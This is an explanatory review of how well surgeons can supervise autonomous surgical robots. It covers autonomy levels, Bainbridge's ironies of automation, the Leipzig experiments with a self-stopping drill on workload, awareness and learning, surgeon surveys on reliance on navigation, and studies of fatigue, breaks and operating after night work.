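# Surgeons supervising autonomous surgical robots: attention, takeover and loss of skill

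## What a supervising surgeon is asked to do

Surgical robots hold and move instruments during an operation. With nearly all of them, a surgeon controls every movement by hand. A few can do part of the work by themselves, following a plan that a surgeon has approved. For example, some mill a cavity in bone for an artificial joint, and others remove prostate tissue with a jet of water. While such a robot cuts, the surgeon watches and has to step in if something goes wrong.

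Much of the case for the safety of these robots rests on the supervising surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, observe that current robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and choose what the robot will do, which leaves the surgeon responsible as the final decision-maker. Researchers have done little to test directly how well people supervise these robots. When Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) searched the literature for *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, they found no study of how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes. Few experiments have had a surgeon supervise a truly autonomous robot, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks: using navigation aids, working in simulators, performing colonoscopies with AI, and driving partly automated cars.

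### Teleoperation and supervised autonomy

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a camera view. The robot's instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements, and the robot starts no movement of its own. The best-known system of this kind is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Its software converts the motion the surgeon wants at the instrument's tip into the motion of many joints, a calculation the surgeon never sees (Yip and Das, 2017, *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*).

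In supervised autonomy, a robot carries out a subtask by itself while a human watches and can stop it or take over. A subtask is a bounded step such as suturing, suction or milling bone. One of Yip and Das's examples is ROBODOC, which prepares bone for joint implants. The surgical team first fixes titanium pins in the patient's leg and takes a CT scan. Software turns the scan into a cutting path, and the surgeon checks it. The system uses the pins to line up the scan with the leg on the table, and the robot mills the bone. Surgeons call this alignment registration, and if it is off by some millimeters, the cut will be too.

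*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarizes a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that splits the work of surgeon and robot into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With a da Vinci, the surgeon does all four. With ROBODOC, the software generates the path, the surgeon selects it by approving it, and the robot executes it. The surgeon's only task while the robot cuts the bone is monitoring.

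Researchers also grade surgical robots from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (no surgeon needed). Only two of these levels matter here. At Lee and colleagues' Level 2, the robot performs a preprogrammed action for one particular task. At their Level 3, it also plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan once the surgeon approves it. Sources assign the levels differently. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3 and found no Level 4 robot among the devices they reviewed. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, calls the same milling a Level 4 action, and Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robot-assisted surgery as a whole has reached Level 4. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because a machine is cutting and a surgeon is watching it whichever level is assigned.

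Battaglia and colleagues distinguish automatic robots, which follow a rigid, predetermined course, from autonomous ones, which change their plan as events unfold. A surgeon supervising an automatic mill can compare the tool's movements with a path drawn beforehand. When a robot computes its next movement from the camera image, there is no such path, so the surgeon has to judge each movement on its merits.

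### Where things stand in late 2026

Most robotic surgery in hospitals is teleoperated. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that surgeons used da Vinci systems in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that a surgeon at a console still controls the camera and instruments on all of these systems.

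Few surgical robots act by themselves. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots among the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Forty-two worked under the surgeon's continuous control, four could perform a preprogrammed task, and three could plan for the patient as well as act. One of the three takes prostate biopsies and another harvests hair follicles for transplants. The third, the TSolution One, mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. The count leaves out other countries, devices cleared after 2023, and machines that few people would call robots. In laser eye surgery, as *Surgery 4.0* points out, the surgeon also sets the parameters, docks the eye and then supervises a programmed sequence. Newer robots are in trials. MedTech Dive reported in 2025 that Monogram Technologies had,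 by the company's account, completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw on a patient, in India, as part of a study of 102 procedures.

Research robots have gone further, on animals and animal tissue. The best-known result is from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with two learned models, a planner that puts the next task or a correction into words and a second model that turns those words into movement. The team tested it on eight gallbladders outside the body, none of them used in its training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. The paper calls this autonomy at the level of a surgical step.

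The step was clipping and cutting the duct and artery that hold the gallbladder, and the organs came from pigs, according to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025). The robot paused for people to load clips and swap tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same group prepared the organs that supplied the training data. People first dissected the tissue until both tubes were plainly visible, and they set aside about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal. The robot's perfect score also came from only eight organs. A robot that failed on 31% of such organs would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty, so the score is weak evidence of how often a supervisor would have to step in.

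In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a robot using learned control had completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits, cutting with electric current. The software meant to recognize the stage of the operation failed with the camera in use, so the surgeon pressed a key to move the robot to each new phase. The current could flow only if an operator's safety interlock allowed it. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes heart-valve work in which a robot implanted a valve in an animal under teleoperation, but supervised, AI-guided positioning has so far worked only in a phantom, an artificial stand-in for the body.

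News reports can blur the line between teleoperation and supervising an autonomous robot. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) describes two operations on pigs in July 2026 in which humanoid robots took part. The surgeons were elsewhere, controlling the robots remotely, so this was teleoperation rather than supervision of an autonomous machine.

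### The chain of supervision

Suppose a robot is milling a thigh bone and the registration has slipped, so the cutter is a few millimeters from where it should be. To rescue the situation, the surgeon must still be watching, notice that something is off, and judge correctly that the cut is wrong and doesn't just look wrong because of the camera angle. The surgeon must then stop the robot before it removes bone that the implant needs, and someone must finish preparing the bone by hand.

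Supervision can go wrong in ways that human-factors researchers call vigilance decrement and complacency. Vigilance decrement is the fall in a person's detection of rare events as a period of watching goes on, and it can affect someone who is trying hard. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A surgeon who looks away from a robot that almost never fails may be behaving sensibly, so calling this complacency requires some idea of how much checking would have been right.

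Noticing and judging both depend on situation awareness: knowing what is happening in the operation, what it means and what is likely to come next. A surgeon can see the cutter clearly and still lack the last two. *Video-based training of situation awareness enhances minimally invasive surgical performance* is a randomized trial in keyhole gallbladder removal. About 12% of the participants trained in situation awareness made major mistakes in placing clips, compared with 33% of the control group. The participants operated with their own hands, though, and maintaining the same awareness while a machine operates may be harder.

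The typical error at the judgment stage is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, when one's own check would have given a better answer. In the milling example, the screen may show the cutter exactly on its planned path because the computer uses the same faulty registration. A surgeon who trusts the screen over how the bone looks is showing automation bias.

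Whether a surgeon can act in time depends on takeover time, the interval between an alarm or visible fault and the surgeon having effective control. Putting a hand on the stop button is only the start of taking control. Workload, the mental and physical demand of a task, affects every stage. Researchers measure it with ratings, a second task or bodily signals. A robot may lower workload for most of an operation and then raise it sharply when the surgeon has to take over.

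Finally, a supervising surgeon needs skill, and can lack it in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. Failure to acquire skill means that a trainee never learned it because a machine or another person did the work during training. Both are equally bad for the patient, but the remedies differ because refresher practice can restore a skill only to someone who once had it.

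A simple model puts the chain into numbers:

P(rescue) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly, having noticed) × P(act in time, having judged)

To rescue an operation, the surgeon must notice a fault, judge it correctly and act in time. Watching affects the first step, and the skill to finish by hand affects the last. Suppose, using invented figures, that a surgeon notices 90% of faults, judges 80% of those correctly and acts in time on 70% of the ones judged correctly. The chance of a rescue is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, so about half the faults get through even though the surgeon does fairly well at each step. An alarm that made noticing certain would raise the chance only to 0.56.

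Each factor covers only the cases that passed the one before, so multiplying a noticing rate from colonoscopy by a reaction time from driving would not give a rescue rate for surgery. A good measurement of one factor still sets an upper limit on the rescue rate. If surgeons notice 60% of a certain kind of fault, they can rescue at most 60% of those cases, however quickly they react. The model counts only faults, so it leaves out the harm a supervisor can do by interrupting a robot that was right.

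### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this chain might weaken as machines improve is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates surgical robots. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when conditions become abnormal, and so must handle the most difficult situations despite not being trusted with the routine work.

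Doing the routine work also kept operators in practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. These physical skills fade without use. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again, and will discover this only when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand would also arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

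Bainbridge also argued, from wartime and postwar research on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. A more basic problem arises when a computer does the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

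Axel Krieger, one of the developers of SRT-H, told Science Friday that the robot corrects small slips by itself, such as a clip that misses the artery on the first try, and that a surgeon would supervise it. Self-correction is good for the patient, but it leaves the surgeon with the faults the robot could not handle, which are likely to be harder to judge than the average fault.

Bainbridge's remedies carry over less easily. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilized instead. Surgery can involve either situation. A bone mill is easy to stop, although stopping it leaves a patient under anesthesia with a half-prepared bone. Stopping a robot that has just cut an artery does not stop the bleeding. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences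 of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

Surgeons may do better than the plant operators Bainbridge describes. A subtask may be over in minutes, well within the half hour or so for which she says people can keep watch when little is happening. The surgeon has also usually done the earlier part of the operation by hand and knows this patient's anatomy. The plant operators came in early to get a similar feel for their process. Bainbridge's paper is also mostly reasoning, supported by some industrial and laboratory studies. It does not measure how fast skill fades or how many faults people miss, so it cannot be used to estimate either for surgery.

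A more reliable robot can also make surgery safer even if its supervisor becomes worse at stepping in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot goes wrong in 10 operations out of 1,000 and the surgeon rescues half of them, so five patients are harmed. A better robot goes wrong once in 1,000 operations, but its supervisor is bored and out of practice and rescues only one fault in five. On average, fewer than one patient in 1,000 is then harmed. Bainbridge's argument therefore does not show that automation makes surgery more dangerous, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts a robot that is not yet safe enough alone on the ground that a surgeon will be watching it.

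She ended her discussion of takeover with training. Operators get practice on the job when alarms are frequent, but the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A surgeon who prepared bone by hand for years before supervising a robot is in the same position as those former operators, but a resident who starts out with the robot is not.

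## A surgical drill that stops itself: effects on workload, awareness and learning

Around 2010, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology and surgeons at University Hospital Leipzig studied a surgical drill that stops itself before it reaches a nerve or a blood vessel. They wanted to measure how skill and awareness change when a machine takes over part of the work, which Bainbridge had mostly reasoned about.

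In ordinary surgical navigation, the surgeon touches a spot inside the patient with a tracked pointer, and a screen shows where that spot lies on the CT scan. The system in Leipzig, called navigated control, continuously tracks the drill itself. Before the operation, someone marks the region of the scan where drilling is safe, leaving out the structures that need protection. During the operation, a camera follows the drill, a computer calculates how far it is from the edge of that region, and the system switches the drill off when it reaches the edge.

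Participants in these experiments held the drill and chose where to cut, while the machine monitored the drilling and took over only the decision of when to stop. This is nearly the reverse of robotic bone milling, in which the robot cuts and the surgeon supervises. If people lose track of the anatomy after handing over that single decision, the risk is probably greater for a surgeon who hands over the whole cut. If they keep track of it, that is much weaker evidence that a supervising surgeon would too, because holding a drill keeps a person more involved than watching does.

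### The simulated ear operation

The task was a mastoidectomy, in which a surgeon drills infected bone out from behind the ear. The surgeon tries to remove as much of it as possible without injuring nearby structures, including the facial nerve, the covering of the brain and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus. Participants worked through a microscope on an artificial skull with replaceable bone inserts, which were 3D-printed from patients' CT scans. Sensors in most of the delicate structures recorded injuries.

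Luz, Mueller and colleagues describe the first experiment in *Automation in Surgery* (2010). Seventeen advanced medical students and new graduates took part, none of whom had ever done a mastoidectomy. The team excluded three of them because of technical problems or because they needed more than three hours. If the slow operations were mostly assisted ones, the published times understate the delay the system causes.

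The remaining 14 practiced twice by hand. Then each operated once with the system and once without it, on different days, and half started with the system. For these two operations the team used a bone in which the sigmoid sinus was out of its usual place, so a participant who repeated what had worked during practice could hit the sinus.

The team measured workload in three ways. The first was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that participants filled in after operating. They rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the team averaged the ratings into a score from 0 to 20.

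The second was a reaction test. A tone sounded about every 90 seconds, and the participant had to press a foot pedal as fast as possible. Someone who needs nearly all their attention for the drilling will respond late, so the delay indicates how much attention is left. When participants had nothing else to do, they took 629 milliseconds on average to respond.

The third was a set of bodily signals, including heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. These may reveal strain that people do not notice or report.

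The team measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which an experimenter stops the task and asks what the person knows at that moment, without letting them look again. Here the stop came partway through, after the participant had opened the antrum, an air-filled space in the bone. The participant turned away from the microscope and answered questions about how close the drill had been to six structures, which steps were complete, what was particular about this patient's anatomy and how long the rest would take. The experimenters could check each answer against the skull, the navigation screen or the clock.

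### What changed with the system

| Measure | With the system | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Average duration | 100 minutes | 64 minutes |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–20) | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Frustration rating alone (0–20) | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Reaction to the tone | 1,151 ms | 1,039 ms |
| Match between estimated and true distances (correlation) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Anatomy questions answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.0 | 1.64 |

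All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have been severe in a patient. However, three injuries are too few to rule out chance. If the system made no difference, each injury would be equally likely with or without it, and all three would happen without it one time in eight. A senior surgeon also judged the finished bones without knowing how they had been drilled, and thought complications less likely after the assisted operations, a statistically significant difference.

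The workload results were mixed. Participants rated the assisted operation as harder work, mostly because it was more frustrating, and they responded to the tone about a tenth of a second later. Yet their heart rate was lower with the system. The team attributes the lower heart rate to less worry about hitting something vital, and the other results to frequent interruptions, which annoyed participants and took up their attention. Both explanations could well be true, but the evidence for less worry is weaker. Blood pressure was already higher before the unassisted operations began, and a measure of heart-rate variability that the team had expected to reflect mental strain showed no difference.

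Participants knew how close the drill was to each structure about equally well in both conditions, and they were about as good at saying what they had done and how much time they still needed. With the self-stopping drill, they did worse only on the anatomy questions. This finding is fragile. The team had predicted a loss of awareness and tested only for that, a test for a change in either direction would not have reached significance, and this was one of four awareness measures. The finding still deserves attention because the errors were mainly about the positions of the brain's covering and the sigmoid sinus, a vein that three participants injured when working by hand. People have less reason to learn where the sinus is if they rely on the machine to protect it.

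The team never made the system fail by letting the drill run past the edge of the safe region. The experiment therefore shows how people work with a working safeguard, but it cannot show whether they would have noticed a failure.

### False stops

Much of the extra work seems to have come from a weakness in the equipment. The camera needs a clear view to track the drill, so whenever something blocked the view, the system stopped the drill, just as it did at the edge of the safe region. Participants looking through the microscope could not tell the two kinds of stop apart without looking up to read the navigation screen. The interruptions were especially frequent in the second half, when participants had to get past the displaced vein and expose the facial nerve. This was also when the system slowed their reactions to the tone the most.

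The team attributed the drawbacks to this particular implementation rather than to the idea of a drill that stops itself. That is a reasonable reading of what they saw, but they did not test a version without false stops.

A second analysis of the same bones suggests that the false stops did more than annoy people. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, used laser measurements of the cavities. An experienced ear surgeon, who did not know who had drilled which bone or how, picked the best one as a reference. For every other bone there are then two errors to calculate:

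Removed in excess = V − V(both)

Wrongly left behind = V(best) − V(both)

V is the volume that the participant removed, V(best) is the volume missing from the reference bone, and V(both) is the volume missing from both bones.

With the system, participants removed an average of 464 cubic millimeters too much, against 1,793 by hand. But they also left behind 688 cubic millimeters that they should have removed, against 449 by hand. Both differences were significant. One of the assisted bones served as the reference and so counted as perfect, but leaving it out would raise the assisted averages only to about 500 and 741. The senior surgeon's overall quality ratings had been almost the same for the two conditions, so they did not reflect the two opposite differences in bone removal.

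Luz and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes mistook a blocked camera for the edge of the safe region and stopped drilling there too early. In a real patient, the infected bone they left could cause a new infection. Luz and colleagues still favor the system because it prevented 1,329 cubic millimeters of excess drilling, while 239 more were left behind. Subtracting one volume from the other makes sense only if drilling away a cubic millimeter too much does as much harm as leaving one behind. Drilling into the facial nerve can paralyze half the face, whereas leftover infection may mean a second operation. The harm also depends on where the bone was, and a simulation cannot measure how the two kinds of harm compare.

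The same problem arises with any robot that can stop for several reasons, because the supervisor has to work out why it stopped before restarting it, waiting or taking over. An automatic stop makes the supervisor almost certain to notice that something has happened, but can make the situation harder to judge correctly.

### Learning with the drill

The Berlin and Leipzig team also tested Bainbridge's concern about people who never did the job by hand. They recruited 21 advanced medical students and randomly assigned 10 to practice by hand and 11 to practice with the system. Each student did one mastoidectomy by hand, then five practice operations on separate days, then another mastoidectomy by hand. After each practice operation, the students compared their work with a model result. This time the team warned them about false stops in advance. Since none of the students could do the operation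 at the start, the experiment could test whether they failed to acquire the skill, but not whether the system causes deskilling.

Both groups improved, by similar amounts on most measures and with no significant difference on any. Average workload ratings in the unaided operation fell from 9.8 to 6.7. Students got an average of 2.0 of the three anatomy questions right at the end, compared with 1.1 at the start, and their estimates of the remaining time were off by about 2 minutes instead of 11. They had seen the questions in the first test, which may explain some of this improvement. There were three injuries in the first round of unaided operations and none in the last.

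The team thought that this was a real finding and not just a consequence of the small sample. Their explanation was that the students could see the bone directly, so they could compare the machine's information with their own view. They thought each stop might also have shown the students where the limit was while keeping them from crossing it.

That may be right, but the experiment could easily have missed a real harm. With groups of 10 and 11, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average student in the better group outperforms about 90% of the other group. A training method could harm learning considerably and still produce a much smaller difference.

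The injury count is even less informative. Students injured something in 3 of their 21 first operations. If they had learned nothing and kept injuring patients at that rate, a group of 11 would still have had a nearly one in five chance of finishing the last round without an injury. Zero injuries in 11 operations is compatible with a true rate as high as 24%.

The ratings of the finished bones also fit poorly with the claim that the differences between the groups were all very small. Over the two tests combined, the group that practiced by hand got better ratings. A statistical test of whether the groups' ratings had changed by different amounts gave a p-value just under 0.10 and an effect size (η² = 0.14) that researchers usually call large. A bigger study should therefore look at the quality of the work first, though these results do not establish that the system hampered learning.

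The final test was also not very demanding. It used a bone with normal anatomy, which the students had already drilled several times. In the first experiment, participants' awareness had suffered when they drilled a bone with a vein out of place, but the final test did not require the students to drill such a bone unaided. The students were also beginners and had an open view of the bone. The team expected a stronger temptation to rely on the machine in keyhole surgery, where it is harder to find one's way. Five laboratory sessions are also a poor model of the years surgeons spend training in a hospital.

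### Experienced surgeons and a drill that only warns

Novices might find any new device a burden, so the team repeated the first comparison with seven experienced surgeons. They produced better results and showed less bodily strain with the system, but they took longer and rated the workload higher. Inexperience therefore does not explain the extra time and workload, although seven surgeons are too few to estimate how large these effects are.

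If the forced stop is the problem, a system that only tells the surgeon how close the drill is should do better. The team had 18 surgeons test such a system, called distance control, and compared it with the self-stopping drill and with no navigation. Distance control gave the same benefits as the self-stopping drill, but added less time and workload and reduced situation awareness less. Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, found a similar pattern in the wider literature. Both kinds of system improve safety, but those that only inform the surgeon seem to shorten operations and lower rated workload, while those that intervene can do the opposite.

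*Improving Surgical Situational Awareness with Signed Distance Field* (2023) describes a virtual-reality mastoidectomy in which an image, a sound or a force on the hand warns the surgeon. Only four people with clinical training tried it, too few to show which form of warning is best. *Critical Anatomy-Preserving & Terrain-Augmenting Navigation (CAPTAiN)* (2025) notes that such live feedback is still uncommon in real operations.

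These results are a problem for supervised autonomy because they favor machines that leave the decision to the surgeon, and a robot that mills bone by itself does not. A distance warning could still help the surgeon supervising such a robot, but it may not help as much as it helps someone holding the drill.

### What surgeons report about their own reliance

In the experiments, people used an unfamiliar machine for a few hours, so the results don't show how surgeons treat navigation that they use regularly. Some of the same researchers had already surveyed 213 surgeons from 94 German hospitals about this, in an earlier paper also called *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009). The survey covered ordinary navigation with a pointer, which cannot stop an instrument.

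Most of the 213 surgeons trusted their systems but still checked them. However, 42 did not recheck the system during a long operation, and seven did not recheck it even before a critical step. Fifteen said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own judgment, and ten doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction.

These answers do not directly give rates of complacency or automation bias, because the navigation will sometimes be right and the surgeon wrong. Confidence about noticing malfunctions is also hard to interpret, since people who miss a malfunction usually do not find out. The sample may be unusually favorable as well, because heads of departments chose who received the questionnaire and many hospitals did not reply. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues concluded that hospitals should make the checks compulsory instead of leaving them to each surgeon, a recommendation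 that does not depend on the exact numbers.

The surgeons did not think that navigation was eroding their own skill, but they expected it to hold back novices who used it from the start. This matches Bainbridge's concern, but both views are opinions, and people have difficulty noticing a slow decline in their own skill. The experiment with 21 students did not support the fear about novices, but for the reasons above it did not rule it out either.

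The surgeons also believed that navigation improved their situation awareness, whereas the novices in the experiment knew less about the anatomy when the drill could stop itself. The two studies involved different machines, and the surgeons reported how aware they felt while the novices were tested on what they knew.

### Workload in robotic surgery since then

Researchers now often use a version of the questionnaire made for surgeons, the Surgery Task Load Index (SURG-TLX). It keeps mental, physical and time demands and adds task complexity, stress and distractions. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Acetabular-only robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty is associated with lower surgeon stress index*, used it in 60 hip replacements by one surgeon, who also wore a shirt that recorded heartbeat and breathing. In half the operations, the surgeon prepared the hip socket and placed the cup with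 the MAKO, a robotic arm that guides the surgeon's tool.

The robotic operations took about 25 minutes longer, yet the surgeon rated them as less demanding, at 4.7 against 5.3. Heart rate hardly differed. A stress index calculated from the variation between heartbeats was lower with the robot, but the gap was largest while the surgeon was opening up the hip, a step done by hand in both groups before the robot did anything. The index therefore cannot simply measure how much the robot helped. Expecting help later could have calmed the surgeon, or the patients could have differed in ways that Yu and colleagues did not record, since the method was chosen mainly by patients' preference.

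Most studies of this kind compare robotic with keyhole surgery, and their results conflict. For removal of part of the pancreas, *Minimally invasive Distal Pancreatectomy eRgonOMic analysis* (2025) gives an average NASA-TLX score of 35.3 with a robot and 50.7 without. For hernia repair, *Short-term outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic TAPP for inguinal hernia repair* (2026) pools 522 robotic and 444 keyhole operations and finds no overall difference, although surgeons rated the physical demand as lower with the robot. These figures measure the work of operating through a robot, so they do not show how demanding it is to watch one.

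The scores also can't be compared across studies. The Leipzig team used a scale from 0 to 20, while *Time neutrality and reduced ecological burden* (2026), a study of robotic knee replacement, uses one from −10 to +10. Surgeons fill in the questionnaire after the operation, so a short moment of overload can go unrecorded if the rest of the operation was calm. For a supervisor, that moment matters most because it is likely to come when the robot fails. Even the item on performance records only how well people feel they did. In *Touching the tumor boundary* (2025), a test of a robot-guided cutting tool, six users rated their own success without any indication of how well they had done.

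Bodily signals avoid the problem of memory, but they can be just as hard to interpret. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, tested software that predicts where a surgeon will act next in keyhole surgery, then crops and enlarges the video around that spot. Surgeons removed 24 gallbladders, half of them with this view on a second screen. With it, their workload ratings fell, they gave the camera assistant fewer instructions, and pupil activity and brain waves pointed to a lower load. (Other researchers want to use such brain signals to decide when a robot should help.)

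However, a cropped picture might lower workload by removing things the surgeon ought to see, and none of those measures would reveal this. The reaction test from Leipzig would at least show whether the surgeon had spare attention, and questions about the edges of the original picture would show whether any of that attention had gone to them.

### What gaze and freeze questions can show

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring awareness than a heart monitor does, because it records where a person looks. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Action-related eye measures to assess surgical expertise*, had experts, trainees and students move small objects in a training box for keyhole surgery. The experts' eyes left one target at almost the same moment as the instrument did, while the students' eyes left about 0.3 seconds after it. The recording failed in 25 of 130 trials, often because of large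 head movements. Students accounted for 19 of the 25 failures, so lost data can distort a comparison between groups. The measure also depends on the person's own hand moving the instrument, so it would have to be adapted for someone who watches a robot move it.

Where people look doesn't always show what they know. In *Measuring Situation Awareness of Surgeons in Laparoscopic Training*, Tien, Atkins and colleagues (2010) put a simulated patient's vital signs on a second screen and tracked the eyes of four experts and four novices. The patient's heartbeat was also audible, so participants could have followed the pulse without looking at the screen. Those who looked at it often might still have taken nothing in.

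SAGAT measures understanding more directly, because its questions have answers that an experimenter can mark right or wrong. It would suit surgeons at a console because, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (2023), immersion in the camera view may reduce their awareness of the room. Most of the health-care tests of SAGAT listed in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (2023) took place in simulations of anesthesia, emergency care and nursing.

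One obstacle is that researchers cannot freeze a real operation to question the surgeon, just as they cannot freeze real traffic to question a driver. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (2021) describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the experimenter asks questions while the task continues, though this gives the person one more thing to attend to. The same paper notes that freezes are more sensitive when they come at random times. In Leipzig they always came after the same step, so participants could have anticipated the questions the second time and prepared for them.

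A freeze question also prompts the surgeon to think about its subject, so a surgeon who can say where the sigmoid sinus is when asked might not have thought of it unprompted as the drill approached.

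## Fatigue and attention in long operations

Operating for three hours may tire a surgeon's hands, eyes and mind, and researchers have measured this fatigue during real operations. A surgeon who watches a robot and waits for a rare event may stop paying attention after twenty minutes. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement and have studied it mostly in people watching simple displays in laboratories. A surgeon who supervises a robot late in a long operation could suffer from both problems.

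### A trial of scheduled breaks

Air traffic controllers and simultaneous interpreters take regular breaks, but surgeons often operate for hours without one. *Effects of intraoperative breaks on mental and somatic operator fatigue* (Engelmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2011) tested whether breaks would help during complex keyhole operations on children at Hannover Medical School. In one group, the surgeon stopped for five minutes after every 25 minutes of work, and the team let the gas out of the child's abdomen during each break. In the other group, the surgeon operated without breaks. A research fellow assigned each operation to a group by drawing a sealed envelope before the first incision.

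The trial covered 51 operations by seven surgeons, each of whom had done more than 300 keyhole procedures. The paper's breakdown by surgeon includes only six surgeons and 50 operations, and one surgeon did 23 of those. The results therefore depend heavily on how well breaks suited a few people.

The main measure was stress hormones in saliva, which the team collected through straws passed behind the surgeon's mask. From about an hour into the operation, surgeons who took breaks had less cortisol. The abstract gives the reduction as 22%, but the averages in the paper (57.8 with breaks and 70.4 without) give 18%. The 22% is how much higher cortisol was without breaks. Testosterone and another hormone, DHEA, did not differ significantly between the groups.

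Before and after each operation, the team tested surgeons' attention by giving them three minutes to mark target letters in rows of b's and p's, with more rows than anyone could finish. Surgeons who had operated without breaks did worse afterward than before, while those who had taken breaks maintained their performance. The difference in the overall score was significant. The difference in errors narrowly missed significance, and the paper describes its size as threefold in one place and fourfold in another. The test indicates how tired surgeons were at the end of an operation, but not whether they had missed anything during it.

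Engelmann and colleagues also counted 64 sudden events in the operations with breaks and 91 in those without. An event was a problem, such as bleeding or losing sight of the operating area, that coincided with a jump in the surgeon's heart rate. Breaks may therefore have prevented problems or left surgeons calmer when problems occurred. Each group had two complications, far too few to compare safety.

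Operations averaged 176 minutes with breaks and 180 without, after correction for complexity. Since breaks took up to five minutes in every thirty, the surgeons may have worked faster between them. But durations varied so much that the results are consistent with breaks saving half an hour or adding about 20 minutes.

Later studies of breaks have had mixed results. *The perceived benefit of intraoperative stress modifiers for surgeons* (2021) found that, in a simulation, a single three-minute pause with a sugary drink did not lower cortisol, heart rate or self-rated stress, although most participants felt more alert. The Hospitalist's *Micropauses During Surgery Lessen Fatigue, Boost Accuracy* reports that surgeons who paused for 20 seconds every 20 minutes were more accurate afterward. The systematic review *Interventions to improve ergonomics in the operating theatre* includes an experiment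 in which short breaks made no significant difference to precision.

When a robot takes over a subtask, the supervising surgeon can rest their hands but has to keep watching. This does not give them the kind of break surgeons had in Hannover, where the whole operation stopped.

### Surgeons who worked the night before

If fatigue harms patients, the harm should be easiest to find after a night with little sleep. In *Outcomes of daytime procedures performed by attending surgeons after night work* (2015), Govindarajan, Urbach and colleagues used records from Ontario, Canada, to identify patients who had one of 12 planned daytime operations performed by a physician who had treated other patients between midnight and 7 a.m. They matched each with a patient who had the same operation performed by the same physician after a night without such work. The study included almost 39,000 patients and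 1,448 surgeons, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Surgery Previous Night Does Not Impact Attending Surgeon Next Day* (2015).

The Hospitalist reported that 22.2% of patients whose surgeon had worked at night died, were readmitted or had a complication within 30 days, compared with 22.4% of other patients. In both groups 1.1% died, and the median operation lasted 2.6 hours.

*Assessment of Perioperative Outcomes Among Surgeons Who Operated the Night Before* (Sun et al., 2022) covered 498,234 daytime operations at 20 US institutions. The surgeon had operated the night before in about 13,000 of them (2.6%). After adjustment for other differences, the risk of death in the hospital or a major complication was 5.9% both for these operations and for the rest.

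These studies are large enough to rule out a big average effect. With about 19,500 patients in each Ontario group, a true increase of more than about 0.6 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with the result. But the studies do not show that a surgeon operates equally well without sleep. A surgeon who feels unfit after a bad night can postpone a planned operation or hand it to a colleague, so the comparison includes only the operations that the surgeon judged safe to do. Comparing surgeons with themselves controls for lasting differences between those who work nights and those who do not, but not for this day-to-day choice.

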